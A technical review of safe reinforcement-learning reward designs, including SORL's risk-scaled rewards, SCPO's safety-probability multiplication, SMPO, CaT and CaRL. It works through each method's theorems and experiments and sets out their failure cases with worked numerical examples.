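Penalties did better in later tests when judged by the trained policy. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with ten seeds per set-up. Some agents had a penalty for violations, and others trained with a safety filter. When tested without a filter, the agents trained with a penalty and no filter were consistently among the best. The table gives the averages for PPO agents that learned to dock in two dimensions.

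| Training | Violations per episode | Steps per episode | Successful dockings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 132 | 261 | 47% |
| Penalty | 1.1 | 759 | 68% |

The agents without a penalty exceeded the speed limit on about half of their steps. Exceeding it didn't end the episode, and the penalty grew with the excess speed, which makes it easier to learn from than a single penalty for a crash. With soft actor-critic, the penalised agents quickly settled on a policy that failed to dock, possibly because the rewards had been designed for PPO.

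Hamilton and colleagues also criticise how other studies test safe methods. When they tried to replicate some of these studies, they found that researchers had tuned the safe method but left the ordinary algorithm at its default settings, or had given the safe method easier starting positions. Correcting for these differences removed almost all of the reported improvement.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the penalty with an algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm tracks the lowest and highest values the critic has estimated and uses the difference as the penalty. If the estimates range from −20 to 30, the penalty is 50. This calculation assumes a controllability of 1, but in a random environment the penalty can grow as failures lower the critic's estimates. In a grid world with lava, the algorithm learned larger penalties when the agent slipped more often.

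They also tested the learned penalty with TRPO, an on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They ran ten seeds on a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the episode. The learned penalty led to far fewer collisions than ordinary TRPO, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier or CPO, even though the two constrained methods had a cost limit of 0. The agent still learned to reach the goal, but its return was lower than with the other methods.

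## Scaling the reward by predicted risk

Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning (SORL) keeps the terminal penalty but also lowers the reward for steps that a safety critic rates as risky, so the robot starts losing reward before it fails. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, also wanted to avoid a risk threshold, because a badly tuned one can lead to a poor policy.

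SORL treats return and safety as two objectives to improve together. One policy dominates another if it earns at least as much return and is at least as safe. When speed and safety conflict, no single reward can ensure that a policy with a higher shaped return dominates one with a lower shaped return. For example, if one robot runs and sometimes falls while another stands still, neither dominates, but a single reward has to rank them. SORL therefore trades return against safety, and a number called the significance factor sets how strongly predicted risk changes the reward.

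### The shaped reward

Let $Q$ be the safety critic's estimate for the current state and action, and let $\lambda$ now stand for the significance factor instead of a Lagrange multiplier. The shaped reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -C & \text{if the step ends in a violation} \\ (1-\lambda Q)\,r & \text{otherwise, if } r \ge 0 \\ \lambda Q\, r & \text{otherwise, if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

SORL trains two safety critics and uses the higher of their estimates. It sets the terminal penalty $C$ using the bound from Thomas and colleagues. The table shows the shaped reward for steps without a violation.

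| Original reward | $\lambda$ | $Q = 0$ | $Q = 0.5$ | $Q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In the thesis that followed the paper, Honari writes both cases without a violation as one formula:

$$\hat r = \max(r, 0) - \lambda Q\,|r|$$

The first term replaces every negative reward with 0. The second subtracts an amount proportional to both the risk and the size of the original reward.

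Suppose each step to the right in the corridor with a pit earns a reward of 1. With a terminal penalty alone, the agent receives 1 for each of its first three steps and then the penalty. With SORL and $\lambda = 1$, the first three rewards are 0.87, 0.78 and 0.64, because the estimated risks in A, B and C are 0.13, 0.216 and 0.36. The agent's reward is therefore reduced at every step before the fall, provided the safety critic has already learned about the pit.

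Because the subtraction is proportional to the size of the reward, multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the shaped rewards by 10, and the same $\lambda$ still works. The RCPO variant that subtracts $\lambda Q$ directly would need a multiplier 10 times larger. However, SORL barely penalizes a robot that is in danger but receiving little reward. With $\lambda = 1$ and a risk of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 for a fast stride with a reward of 1, but only 0.005 for a robot teetering on the spot with a reward of 0.01.

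### Negative rewards vanish where the risk is near zero

If the critic estimates no risk, a step with a reward of −1 gets a shaped reward of 0, the same as a step with a reward of −0.01. The robot then has no immediate reason to prefer the step with the smaller penalty.

This can change which policy is best even when nothing is dangerous. Suppose one safe gait earns 1 at every step, while another lurches forward and back, earning 3 and −2 in turn. The steady gait averages 1 and the lurching gait 0.5. After shaping, the lurching gait earns 3 and 0 in turn, for an average of 1.5, so it becomes the better policy. The significance factor can't correct this, because it has no effect when the risk is 0.

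The effect matters most in tasks with mainly negative rewards. Honari describes a robot arm that has to move a cup of coffee to a goal and pour it. In the simplest version, the reward is −2 times the distance to the goal until the cup is within 5 centimetres, and positive after that. Honari trained this robot with a different method, but under SORL's formula, a cup far away and a cup almost at the goal would both earn 0 if the critic predicted no risk, so distance would no longer guide the arm. It would first have to reach the goal by chance or by following errors in the risk estimates.

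In SORL's running tasks, robots earn reward for moving forward, so a robot that already walks well probably receives few negative rewards. An untrained robot that spends effort without moving forward receives more.

### Positive rewards can turn negative

When $\lambda Q$ exceeds 1, the robot loses reward for a step that would normally earn some. With $\lambda = 2$, this happens when the estimated risk is above 0.5. A fast stride with a reward of 1 and an estimated risk of 0.6 then has a shaped reward of −0.2, so standing still is better.

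The safety discount limits how often this can happen. If a step doesn't end in a violation, any failure is at least one step further ahead, so an exact critic's estimate can't exceed the safety discount. With a discount of 0.6, an exact estimate can turn a positive reward negative only if $\lambda$ is above $1/0.6$, or about 1.67. But a neural network's estimate can be wrong, and SORL uses the higher of two estimates. If one network wrongly outputs 0.9 for a safe stride, the reward turns negative for any $\lambda$ above about 1.11.

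### The safety theorem

Honari and colleagues prove that, under a condition on $\lambda$, every safe action has a higher optimal value under the shaped reward than every unsafe action. An action is unsafe here if it leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state. They make three assumptions:

1. The original reward lies between a negative minimum $r_{\min}$ and a positive maximum $r_{\max}$.
2. Each state is either certainly unsafe or certainly not.
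3. Every irrecoverable state leads to a failure within $H$ steps, whatever the robot does.

The second assumption makes the safety labels certain, but the proof also requires each action to be either safe or unsafe. This rules out a stride that usually works but sometimes makes the robot slip.

Like Thomas and colleagues' proof, this one compares the best possible unsafe behaviour with the worst possible safe behaviour, but it also includes the risk-based changes to the reward. If the robot has been in an irrecoverable region for $t$ steps, it will fail within $H-t$ more steps, so an exact critic must estimate a risk of at least $\gamma_s^{H-t}$. With a safety discount of 0.6 and $H = 10$, this minimum is 0.006 on entry, 0.078 after five steps and 0.6 one step before the failure.

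At best, an unsafe action earns the highest reward for $H$ steps, reduced by the minimum risk, and then incurs the penalty forever:

$$R_{\text{unsafe}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(1 - \lambda\gamma_s^{H-t}\big)\,r_{\max} \;-\; \gamma^H\,\frac{C}{1-\gamma}$$

The full theorem also covers earlier failures and uses the length that gives the highest return. At the settings below, that length is the full $H$ steps if $\lambda$ is below about 3.7.

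After a safe action, the robot at worst receives the lowest reward at every step, with the highest risk estimate that the proof allows, $\gamma_s$:

$$R_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\lambda\,\gamma_s\, r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

The estimate can be above 0 even in a safe state, because the current policy may still do something dangerous later. The theorem's condition is that the difference between the two returns must be positive:

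$$\Delta = R_{\text{safe}} - R_{\text{unsafe}} > 0$$

The two bounds on risk hold for any policy the safety critic evaluates, so the proof doesn't depend on how the shaped reward changes as the policy and its risk change.

However, the formula for $R_{\text{safe}}$ isn't always a lower bound on safe behaviour, because it doesn't account for positive rewards that become negative. Suppose rewards range from −0.1 to 1, with $\lambda = 2$ and an estimated risk of 0.6. The lowest original reward becomes −0.12, but a reward of 1 becomes −0.2, which is lower. This problem doesn't arise when the lowest reward is at least as large in magnitude as the highest, as in a range from −1 to 1.

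### The condition limits the significance factor

Take rewards between −1 and 1, a reward discount of 0.99, a safety discount of 0.6, $H = 10$, and $C$ just above its minimum of about 1.21. The reward part of the unsafe return is $9.56 - 1.38\lambda$, and the endless penalty subtracts 109.56. The safe return is $-60\lambda$. This gives

$$\Delta \approx -60\lambda - (-100 - 1.38\lambda) = 100 - 58.6\lambda$$

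The condition therefore holds only if $\lambda$ is below about 1.7.

| $\lambda$ | Worst safe return | Best unsafe return | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.5 | −30 | −100.7 | 70.7 |
| 1 | −60 | −101.4 | 41.4 |
| 1.5 | −90 | −102.1 | 12.1 |
| 2 | −120 | −102.8 | −17.2 |

The paper requires the significance factor $\lambda$ to be positive, but the condition also holds at 0, where the safety critic has no influence on the reward, so the guarantee comes from the terminal penalty. Under the theorem, giving more weight to predicted risk weakens the guarantee, because increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 lowers the worst safe return by 60 but the best unsafe return by only 1.4.

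The result follows from assuming that safe behaviour may look risky forever. Once the policy is safe, an exact critic gives its actions a risk of 0, so $\lambda$ no longer reduces their reward. The risk-based part of the shaping may still make learning faster or safer, but the theorem doesn't show this.

A safety critic with a longer horizon makes the condition stricter. With a safety discount of 0.9 instead of 0.6, safe actions could have estimated risks of up to 0.9, so $\lambda$ would have to stay below about 1.2.

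### How often the algorithm applies the penalty

The proof subtracts $C$ at every step after the failure, forever. In the published pseudocode, SORL stores a reward of $-C$ for the step that ends in a violation, and then the episode ends. Honari states in the thesis that the proof assumes the agent stays in the unsafe state for the rest of the episode, but in the experiments a violation ends the episode.

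As with Thomas and colleagues' bound, the proof fails if the robot incurs the penalty only once. The best unsafe return in the example is then

$$9.56 - 1.38\lambda - 0.904 \times 1.21 \approx 8.5 - 1.4\lambda$$

The worst safe return is still $-60\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the unsafe return is 8.5 and the safe return is 0. Raising $\lambda$ widens this gap, so no significance factor of 0 or more satisfies the condition.

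SORL's pseudocode doesn't include Thomas and colleagues' remedy, which is a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$ (about 121 here), but anyone implementing SORL can add it. Without the penalty, a robot that falls loses only a little more than one step of the highest reward, plus whatever reward it could have collected afterwards.

A larger penalty also makes the early warnings matter less. In the corridor example with $\lambda = 1$, the shaping subtracts about 0.7 from the reward before the fall, which is more than half of a single penalty of 1.21 but less than 1% of a penalty of 121. If the algorithm applies $C$ only once, much of the incentive to avoid falls may come from the risk estimates, although the proof relies on the penalty.

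Even with the right penalty, the theorem has the same gap as SMBPO's, because Honari and colleagues also use soft actor-critic, which samples its actions. The theorem doesn't limit violations during training either.

### A theorem that requires more weight on risk

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, subtract $\lambda$ times the estimated risk from the reward, as the RCPO variant does. Their theorem gives $\lambda$ a minimum instead of a maximum.

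A classifier estimates the risk by comparing steps from failed episodes with steps from all episodes. Nobody has to label a step as certainly safe, which would be difficult because a failure might still follow. The method also ends a training episode when the predicted risk exceeds $\eta$, a threshold that SORL does not need.

For the theorem, Zhang and Guo assume that the predicted risk rises in a straight line from the start of an unsafe episode to the failure. If the failure comes after $H$ steps and the risk passes the threshold after $T$ steps, their condition is

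$$\lambda > \frac{(1-\gamma^H)(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{\eta\,\gamma^T\,(1-\gamma^{H-T})}$$

If the rewards, reward discount and $H$ are the same as before, the threshold is 0.5 and the initial risk is 0, the risk passes the threshold after five steps. The significance factor must then be above about 8.2, nearly five times SORL's maximum.

The two proofs make different assumptions about how much the risk term reduces the reward for safe behaviour. Zhang and Guo assume that it does not reduce the reward of a safe episode at all, so raising $\lambda$ only makes failure less attractive. Their proof has no terminal penalty and compares episodes of equal length, so it relies on the risk term alone to make failure score lower than safe behaviour. SORL's proof has a large terminal penalty but allows for safe behaviour always having a high estimated risk.

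Zhang and Guo's assumption is reasonable once the policy is safe and the classifier recognises that it is. Early in training, the classifier may still give safe actions high risk estimates, and a large $\lambda$ could then make the robot avoid them. SORL's proof allows for that error but wrongly treats it as permanent. Neither number is a good guide to the best significance factor in practice.

### Choosing $\lambda$ through $\Delta$

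Honari and colleagues use the gap $\Delta$ from the theorem as a tuning parameter, which they call the algorithm's aggressiveness. The engineer picks a target for $\Delta$, and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ to match it as closely as possible. A target near 0 is aggressive because the gap between safe and unsafe actions is then small. A large target is conservative, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a negative one.

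At each step, the algorithm updates the lowest and highest rewards it has seen, recalculates $C$, and solves the equation for $\lambda$. With the discounts and $H$ from the example and $C$ at its minimum, the equation is

$$\lambda = \frac{100\,|r_{\min}| - \Delta}{60\,|r_{\min}| - 1.38\,r_{\max}}$$

Suppose the target is 50 and rewards have so far ranged from −1 to 1, so the algorithm sets $\lambda$ to 0.85. If the robot then gets a single reward of −2, $\lambda$ rises to 1.26. It stays there even after the robot has learned to avoid such steps, because the recorded minimum can't go back up. One unusual reward can change how strongly the algorithm reacts to risk for the rest of training.

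If the highest unsafe return comes from a failure before step $H$, the equation is no longer linear in $\lambda$, and the algorithm searches for a solution near an initial value. Honari reports that the longest delay almost always gives the highest return, so the linear equation usually applies.

The word "aggressive" can be misleading, because a more aggressive setting usually takes away more reward for risky steps. In this formula, lowering $\Delta$ raises $\lambda$ unless the highest reward is more than about 43 times the size of the lowest. A very conservative target can switch off the risk-based shaping. If the lowest reward so far is −1, even $\lambda = 0$ gives a $\Delta$ of only 100, so a target of 500 would push $\lambda$ towards 0.

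Honari argues that $\Delta$ sets the trade-off between reward and safety directly, while a threshold first restricts the policy and leaves the trade-off to the optimisation. But $\Delta$ is harder to interpret. A threshold of 0.1 on an undiscounted failure probability means that one episode in ten may fail. A $\Delta$ of 150 is a difference between two hypothetical returns, and it would become 1500 if all rewards were multiplied by 10. The engineer still has to choose the safety discount and $H$ too.

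### One robot gains from a low $\Delta$, another from a high one

Honari and colleagues tested different targets on two simulated robots, the two-legged Walker2D and the four-legged Ant. Both had to move forward quickly, but a fall or a speed above the limit ended the episode. The researchers plotted the policy's return against the number of violations so far, which shows how many times the robot failed before reaching a given performance.

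The comparison included low targets for $\Delta$ (−100 and −50) and high, more conservative ones (about 500 and 300). The theorem's guarantee applies only to the high targets. The agent earned higher returns with fewer violations on Walker2D when $\Delta$ was low, while on Ant it did better and was safer when $\Delta$ was high.

Honari and colleagues suggest that the robots' different movements and constraints explain the result. A task in which Ant must run in a circle between two walls also needed a conservative target. The link between $\Delta$ and $\lambda$ is another possible explanation. A low target probably gave Walker2D a stronger warning before each violation, which may have helped it learn to avoid them. For Ant, the same warning may have removed too much reward from steps it needed to practise. We can't separate these explanations because Honari and colleagues report results by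 $\Delta$ and not by $\lambda$.

The ablation covers only two robots, so it gives little evidence about which target would suit a third. It shows that a larger $\Delta$ doesn't reliably mean fewer violations. $\Delta$ also has to be chosen fairly precisely, since Honari and colleagues found that performance changed significantly when they moved it by about 50. SORL therefore replaces the risk threshold with another number that someone has to tune for each task. In a seven-task benchmark, Honari and colleagues chose $\Delta$ separately for each task.

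### Learning the significance factor during training

Honari's thesis tries to remove this tuning with Adaptive SORL, which starts with $\lambda = 1$ and adjusts it in four steps:

1. The algorithm updates the policy using a critic for the shaped reward. This critic receives $\lambda$ as an extra input.
2. It draws a new batch of states and estimates the updated policy's return with a separate reward critic.
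3. It calculates how a slightly different $\lambda$ would have changed this estimate, and moves $\lambda$ in the direction that increases it.
4. It accepts the new $\lambda$ only if $\Delta$ remains above 0.

The third step requires second derivatives of the critic. These are 0 almost everywhere in networks built from ReLU units, whose output is made of straight-line pieces, so $\lambda$ would never change. Honari used GELU, a smooth alternative. The algorithm also limits the size of each change to $\lambda$, because large changes can destabilise training.

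Adaptive SORL chooses $\lambda$ to increase return and relies on the condition $\Delta > 0$ for safety, so the condition matters more than in the original method. If the algorithm applies the terminal penalty only once, a positive $\Delta$ no longer guarantees that safe actions have higher values. Safety then influences $\lambda$ mainly through the penalties in the reward critic's data.

Adaptive SORL was among the methods with the best combinations of return and failure rate on the four running tasks, but other methods did better on both measures on the other three tasks, which involved moving in a circle between walls or turning an egg with a robot hand. Honari suggests that learning $\lambda$ needed too much data in those three tasks. The factor also fluctuated during training, although $\Delta$ stayed fairly close to the hand-tuned value in four of the seven tasks.

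*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) returned to the Lagrangian approach and kept the risk threshold, but let the algorithm adjust it during training. This saves tuning, but the threshold is no longer a fixed limit chosen by an engineer. They used the method for the coffee-pouring arm, counting a collision or a spill as a violation. According to Honari's thesis, a policy trained directly on the physical arm, without penalties for acceleration or spills in its reward, performed comparably to policies trained in simulation. Across versions of the task, more detailed rewards could raise the success rate, while treating spills as violations made the arm move more smoothly.

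## Cancelling reward earned on unsafe trajectories

SORL reduces the reward for a step when a violation is likely soon afterwards. Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, look at the whole episode instead. Their method, Safety Critic Policy Optimization (SCPO), multiplies each reward by the probability that the episode's total cost stays within a fixed budget:

$$r' = r(s,a)\; Q_{\text{ok}}(s,a)$$

If an action is certain to take the agent over its budget, $Q_{\text{ok}}$ is 0 and the agent gets no reward for it. If the episode is certain to stay within budget, $Q_{\text{ok}}$ is 1 and the reward doesn't change.

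This critic therefore measures safety, whereas the safety critics in earlier sections measure risk. The paper's prose describes the critic as the probability of an unsafe trajectory, but its formal definition is the probability of a safe one. The formal definition is correct, because implementing the prose description would cancel the reward for safe behaviour and keep it for violations.

### Adding the spent budget to the state

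Mhamed and Gu use a small example to show that the agent's policy has to take into account how much of the budget has been used. The example has two states, ten-step episodes and a budget of five. Staying in one of the states uses 1 unit of budget per step. The agent should stay there for five steps and then leave, but a policy based only on the current state has the same probability of leaving at every step. If that probability is 20%, the agent stays too long in about a third of episodes ($0.8^5$) and leaves after a single step in a fifth of them.

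SCPO therefore adds the spent share of the budget to the state:

$$u_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\text{cost so far}}{d},\; 0,\; 1+\Delta\Big)$$

$d$ is the budget and $\Delta$ is a tiny number. All states over budget get the same value, $1+\Delta$, because the agent should behave the same way no matter how far over budget it is. In the example, this increases the number of states from two to 20.

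Sauté RL also tracks the budget in its state. As Sootla and colleagues note, costs are never negative, so an episode that ends within its budget was within it at every step, and the algorithm can check the limit at each step. Sauté RL changes the reward only once the budget has run out, whereas SCPO starts reducing the reward as soon as exceeding the budget becomes likely.

Mhamed and Gu trained a simulated ball to move fast, with a cost of 1 for each step above a speed of 2.5. When the state included the budget, the policy reached its highest return sooner and held a steady speed. Without the budget, the policy sped up and then slowed down, and ended with a similar return.

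### Why the agent can multiply step by step

The goal is to count only the return of safe trajectories. Let $f(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ stays within budget and 0 if it doesn't. The objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[f(\tau)\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\, f(\tau)\big]$$

At step $t$, the agent doesn't yet know $f(\tau)$, but it can use the average of $f(\tau)$ given the current state and action. That average is $Q_{\text{ok}}(s_t,a_t)$. The past doesn't have to enter separately, because the state already shows whether the agent has overspent, and it can't win any budget back. Replacing $f(\tau)$ with this average gives

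$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,Q_{\text{ok}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Suppose a robot earns 1 for its first step. It then takes either a short step that earns 1, with probability 0.8, or a long stride that earns 5 but breaks the budget. Ignoring the discount, safe trajectories contribute $0.8 \times (1+1) = 1.6$. Counting step by step also gives 1.6, because the first reward contributes $1 \times 0.8$, the short step contributes $0.8 \times 1$ and the stride contributes nothing.

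### When a large reward outweighs the risk

Counting only the reward from safe trajectories doesn't guarantee that the agent will act safely. In the paper's three-state example, one action earns 200 but breaks the budget half the time, and the other earns 20 and is always safe. Multiplying 200 by the 50% chance of staying within budget still leaves the risky action worth 100, so the agent prefers it.

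Mhamed and Gu fix this by raising the safety probability to a power $k$. The table shows what each action is worth for different values of $k$. The last column comes from a second example, in which even the safer action stays within budget only 70% of the time.

| $k$ | Reward 200, 50% safe | Reward 20, always safe | Reward 20, 70% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 14 |
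| 4 | 12.5 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 20 | 1.15 |

A $k$ of 4 is enough in the first example, but the second needs a higher value, such as 8. If $k$ grows without limit, both actions in the second example are worth 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. The engineer therefore has to tune $k$, much like a penalty.

Moderate values of $k$ do little to deter the agent from taking small risks. With $k = 4$, a 1% risk lowers the reward by about 4%, so the agent accepts it in exchange for 5% more reward. $k$ would have to be at least 69 for the agent to refuse a 1% risk that doubles the reward.

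The repair also depends on when the reward arrives. Suppose the risky action itself earns nothing, but the agent collects the 200 one step later if it is still within budget. By then the danger has passed and $Q_{\text{ok}}$ is 1, so the reward counts in full whatever the value of $k$. The risky action is worth 100 again and beats the safe one. This contradicts the paper's theorem that the best policy is certain to be safe when $k$ is infinite and rewards are non-negative. The same thing happens when a ball squeezes past a hazard to reach a prize on the other side. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also has a theorem on how a multiplicative gate fails once discounted future value counts.

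Discounting weakens the cancellation further. Mhamed and Gu train the critic with a safety discount of 0.995. If a 250-step episode goes over budget only at its last step, the critic's target for the first step is $1 - 0.995^{249}$, or about 0.71, although the trajectory was unsafe. With $k = 4$, the first step keeps about a quarter of its reward.

### Negative rewards and the cost term

SCPO assumes that rewards are never negative. Multiplying a reward of −1 by a safety probability of 0.2 gives −0.2, so the penalty for a bad step shrinks as danger increases. Mhamed and Gu avoid this by adding a constant to every reward.

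That constant also changes how cautious the agent is. Suppose one action is safe and has a reward of 1, while another has a reward of 3 but is only 40% likely to be safe. With $k = 1$, they are worth 1 and 1.2, so the agent chooses the risky action. If the engineer adds 1 to both rewards, they are worth 2 and 1.6, and the agent chooses the safe one. As the constant grows, the choice depends more on the safety probability and less on the original rewards.

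There is another problem when an untrained policy breaks the budget in every episode. An accurate critic then outputs 0 everywhere, which removes all reward. SCPO's full formula adds a cost term, weighted by $\beta$, to give the agent some direction:

$$r' = r\,Q_{\text{ok}}^k - \beta\,(1 - Q_{\text{ok}}^k)\,c$$

When every action is unsafe, the agent learns to reduce its costs. The term also distinguishes between two actions that are equally likely to exceed the budget but by very different amounts.

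Mhamed and Gu present the Lagrangian method as the special case $k = 0$. But in the formula above, $Q_{\text{ok}}^0$ is 1, so the cost term vanishes and only the ordinary reward is left. The claim holds for a version in the paper's appendix, which subtracts $\beta c$ without the factor in brackets. Setting $k = 0$ there gives $r - \beta c$, the penalised reward of RCPO, although $\beta$ stays fixed during training.

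### Tests of SCPO

Mhamed and Gu built SCPO on PPO's clipped update and tested it with a simulated ball on four tasks. Episodes lasted up to 250 steps, and they used four random seeds.

| Task | Cost comes from | Budget | $k$ | $\beta$ | Added to each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Leaving the area between two lines | 25 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Run | Going too fast or crossing a boundary | 25 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
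| Gather | Collecting red balls | 0.2 | 4 | 15 | 0.05 |
| Reach | Touching an obstacle or entering marked zones | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |

The five baselines were TRPO without a constraint, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, CPO, primal-dual optimization (another multiplier method) and projection-based CPO, which moves the policy back towards the allowed set after each update. SCPO's final return was similar to theirs on most tasks and clearly higher on Gather. Its costs fell below the limit sooner and varied less. The paper shows these results as learning curves and doesn't include a table of final scores.

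The comparison favours SCPO in several ways. Its settings vary by task, and its policy observes the remaining budget, which the baselines' policies don't in their standard versions. SCPO also has a stricter safety criterion. On Gather, a limit of 0.2 on average cost allows one red ball in every five episodes, but SCPO treats any episode with a red ball as unsafe. This stricter definition should lower costs even without a better algorithm.

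Mhamed and Gu also tested SCPO on a cart-and-pole task in which an untrained policy nearly always exceeds the budget. With $\beta = 3$, SCPO quickly found a safe policy and then improved its return, which supports using the cost term.

### Cost-modulated rewards

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply the reward by a weight that depends on expected cost instead of on the probability of staying within budget. Their algorithm, Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO), also builds on PPO. It adds the cost so far to a cost critic's estimate of future cost. If $C$ is this total and $d$ the limit, the weight is

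$$w(C) = \frac{b^d}{b^d-1}\big(1 - b^{\,C-d}\big)$$

The base $b$ sets how sharply the weight drops. With their settings of $b = 3$ and $d = 25$, the reward hardly changes until the total is close to the limit:

| Expected total cost | 0 | 20 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.996 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 | −2 | −26 |

Beyond the limit the weight is negative, which turns a positive reward into a penalty and a negative reward into a bonus. In Safety Gym's goal tasks, a robot loses reward when it moves away from its goal, so a robot over its limit would gain reward by moving away. The formula is meant to approximate a rule that gives a large penalty whatever the original reward, but the approximation works only for positive rewards.

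The critic discounts future costs too heavily to forecast the total for a whole episode. Suppose a policy's costs average 25 over a 1,000-step episode, or 0.025 per step. With the paper's discount of 0.99, an exact critic would predict a future cost of about 2.5 at the start, so the weight stays close to 1 until the robot has incurred a cost of about 20. Zhang and Guo also penalise large estimates in the critic's loss to prevent overestimation. If the critic could fit every value separately, this penalty would lower the 2.5 to about 0.23. Most of the protection therefore comes from counting past costs. The policy doesn't receive that count, so it has to guess, like the agent in the two-state example.

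SMPO's policy gradient has an extra term that makes costly next actions less likely, because the weight depends on the critic and the critic depends on the policy. This term is strongest near and above the limit, where the weight changes fastest.

Zhang and Guo tested SMPO on six Safety Gym tasks with two kinds of robot and three runs each. Its costs stayed close to the limit of 25. On all six tasks it earned more reward than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and Constraint Penalized Q-learning, which stops value updates in potentially unsafe situations. Ordinary PPO and CPO earned more on some tasks but went far over the limit. Without the extra gradient term, SMPO's reward rose much more slowly and varied more between runs. These results are also learning curves, and three runs are few for methods whose results vary this much.

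### Multiplying without a safety critic

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), short for "constraints as terminations", scales down the rewards after a violation instead of those before it. It converts the size of the violation into a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, then multiplies the current reward and all later ones by $1-\delta$. If a robot's expected future return is 40, a violation with $\delta = 0.25$ reduces it by 10. For a given $\delta$, the penalty is therefore proportional to the expected return. Adding this to PPO takes only a few changed lines of code.

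They used partial cancellation to train a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints. On flat ground in simulation, the robot exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time and earned a reward of 683. With a penalty-based version of PPO, it exceeded them 8% of the time and earned 593. When any violation cancelled all later reward, the robot earned nothing, much as it would in SCPO if $k$ were infinite and no safe policy were attainable. The real robot climbed stairs and a high platform using the policy trained with partial cancellation.

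Engineers often combine such a scheme with small penalties, such as one for using too much power. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, point out that the multiplication then shrinks the penalties too. If the power penalty is 2 and a violation has a $\delta$ of 0.25, the penalty falls to 1.5, and with $\delta = 1$ it disappears. Violations often involve high power, so the penalty shrinks just when it matters most. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues instead replace each penalty $\psi$ with a positive reward, $\exp(-\psi/\mu)$, which is highest when $\psi$ is 0.

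The simulated robot, which had four legs and an arm and worked in lunar gravity, never fell or hit anything with its body in 5,000 test episodes. It exceeded its knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a policy trained without the softer constraints. It broke its speed limit 11.6% of the time, partly because it could reach the most distant targets only by moving at the limit throughout. Both policies used positive rewards, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of replacing penalties.

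A driving experiment comes closer to comparing sums with products. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards a simulated car for the share of its route it completes, multiplied by factors below 1 for offences such as speeding. It compares this with an established reward that adds terms for speed, position and direction. With small training batches, the summed reward gave a better driving score, 34 to 21. With batches four times as large, the product's score rose to 38 and the sum's fell to 2, because on many routes the car could earn a high summed reward without driving. The summed reward also relied on hand-written driving rules, so the difference in scores may not come only from adding rather than multiplying.

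Language models are a simple case because the reward is for a single answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward equal to helpfulness times safety, both scored from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets 0 however helpful it is. But a borderline answer can still earn more than a safe one, as in SCPO's three-state example. An answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.5 gets 0.5, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.4 gets only 0.4.

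### Multiplying or subtracting

If a safe action has a reward of 2 and a risky one has a reward of 5 and a 70% chance of failure, multiplying each reward by the probability of safety gives 2 and 1.5. Subtracting 5 times the probability of failure from each reward gives the same values. The table shows how the two methods' results differ when the example changes.

| Change | Multiplying: safe, risky | Subtracting: safe, risky |
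|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1.5 | 2, 1.5 |
| All rewards 10 times larger | 20, 15 | 20, 46.5 |
| All rewards lowered by 6 | −4, −0.3 | −4, −4.5 |
| Critic predicts certain failure everywhere | 0, 0 | −3, 0 |
| Critic predicts no risk anywhere | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |

As with SORL, multiplying the reward still works when rewards are rescaled, unlike subtracting from it. SCPO loses part of this advantage when it uses its cost term or adds a constant, because both depend on the reward scale. Subtracting works better with negative rewards. It also keeps penalizing further violations after the budget is used up, when a purely multiplicative reward is 0 whatever the agent does.

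Early in training, a critic that predicts no danger helps neither method. One that predicts danger everywhere is worse for multiplication than for subtraction, because multiplication then removes the task reward. With subtraction, the agent still learns which actions earn more reward, but it doesn't learn which are safe, and it may learn to end episodes early to avoid the penalties.

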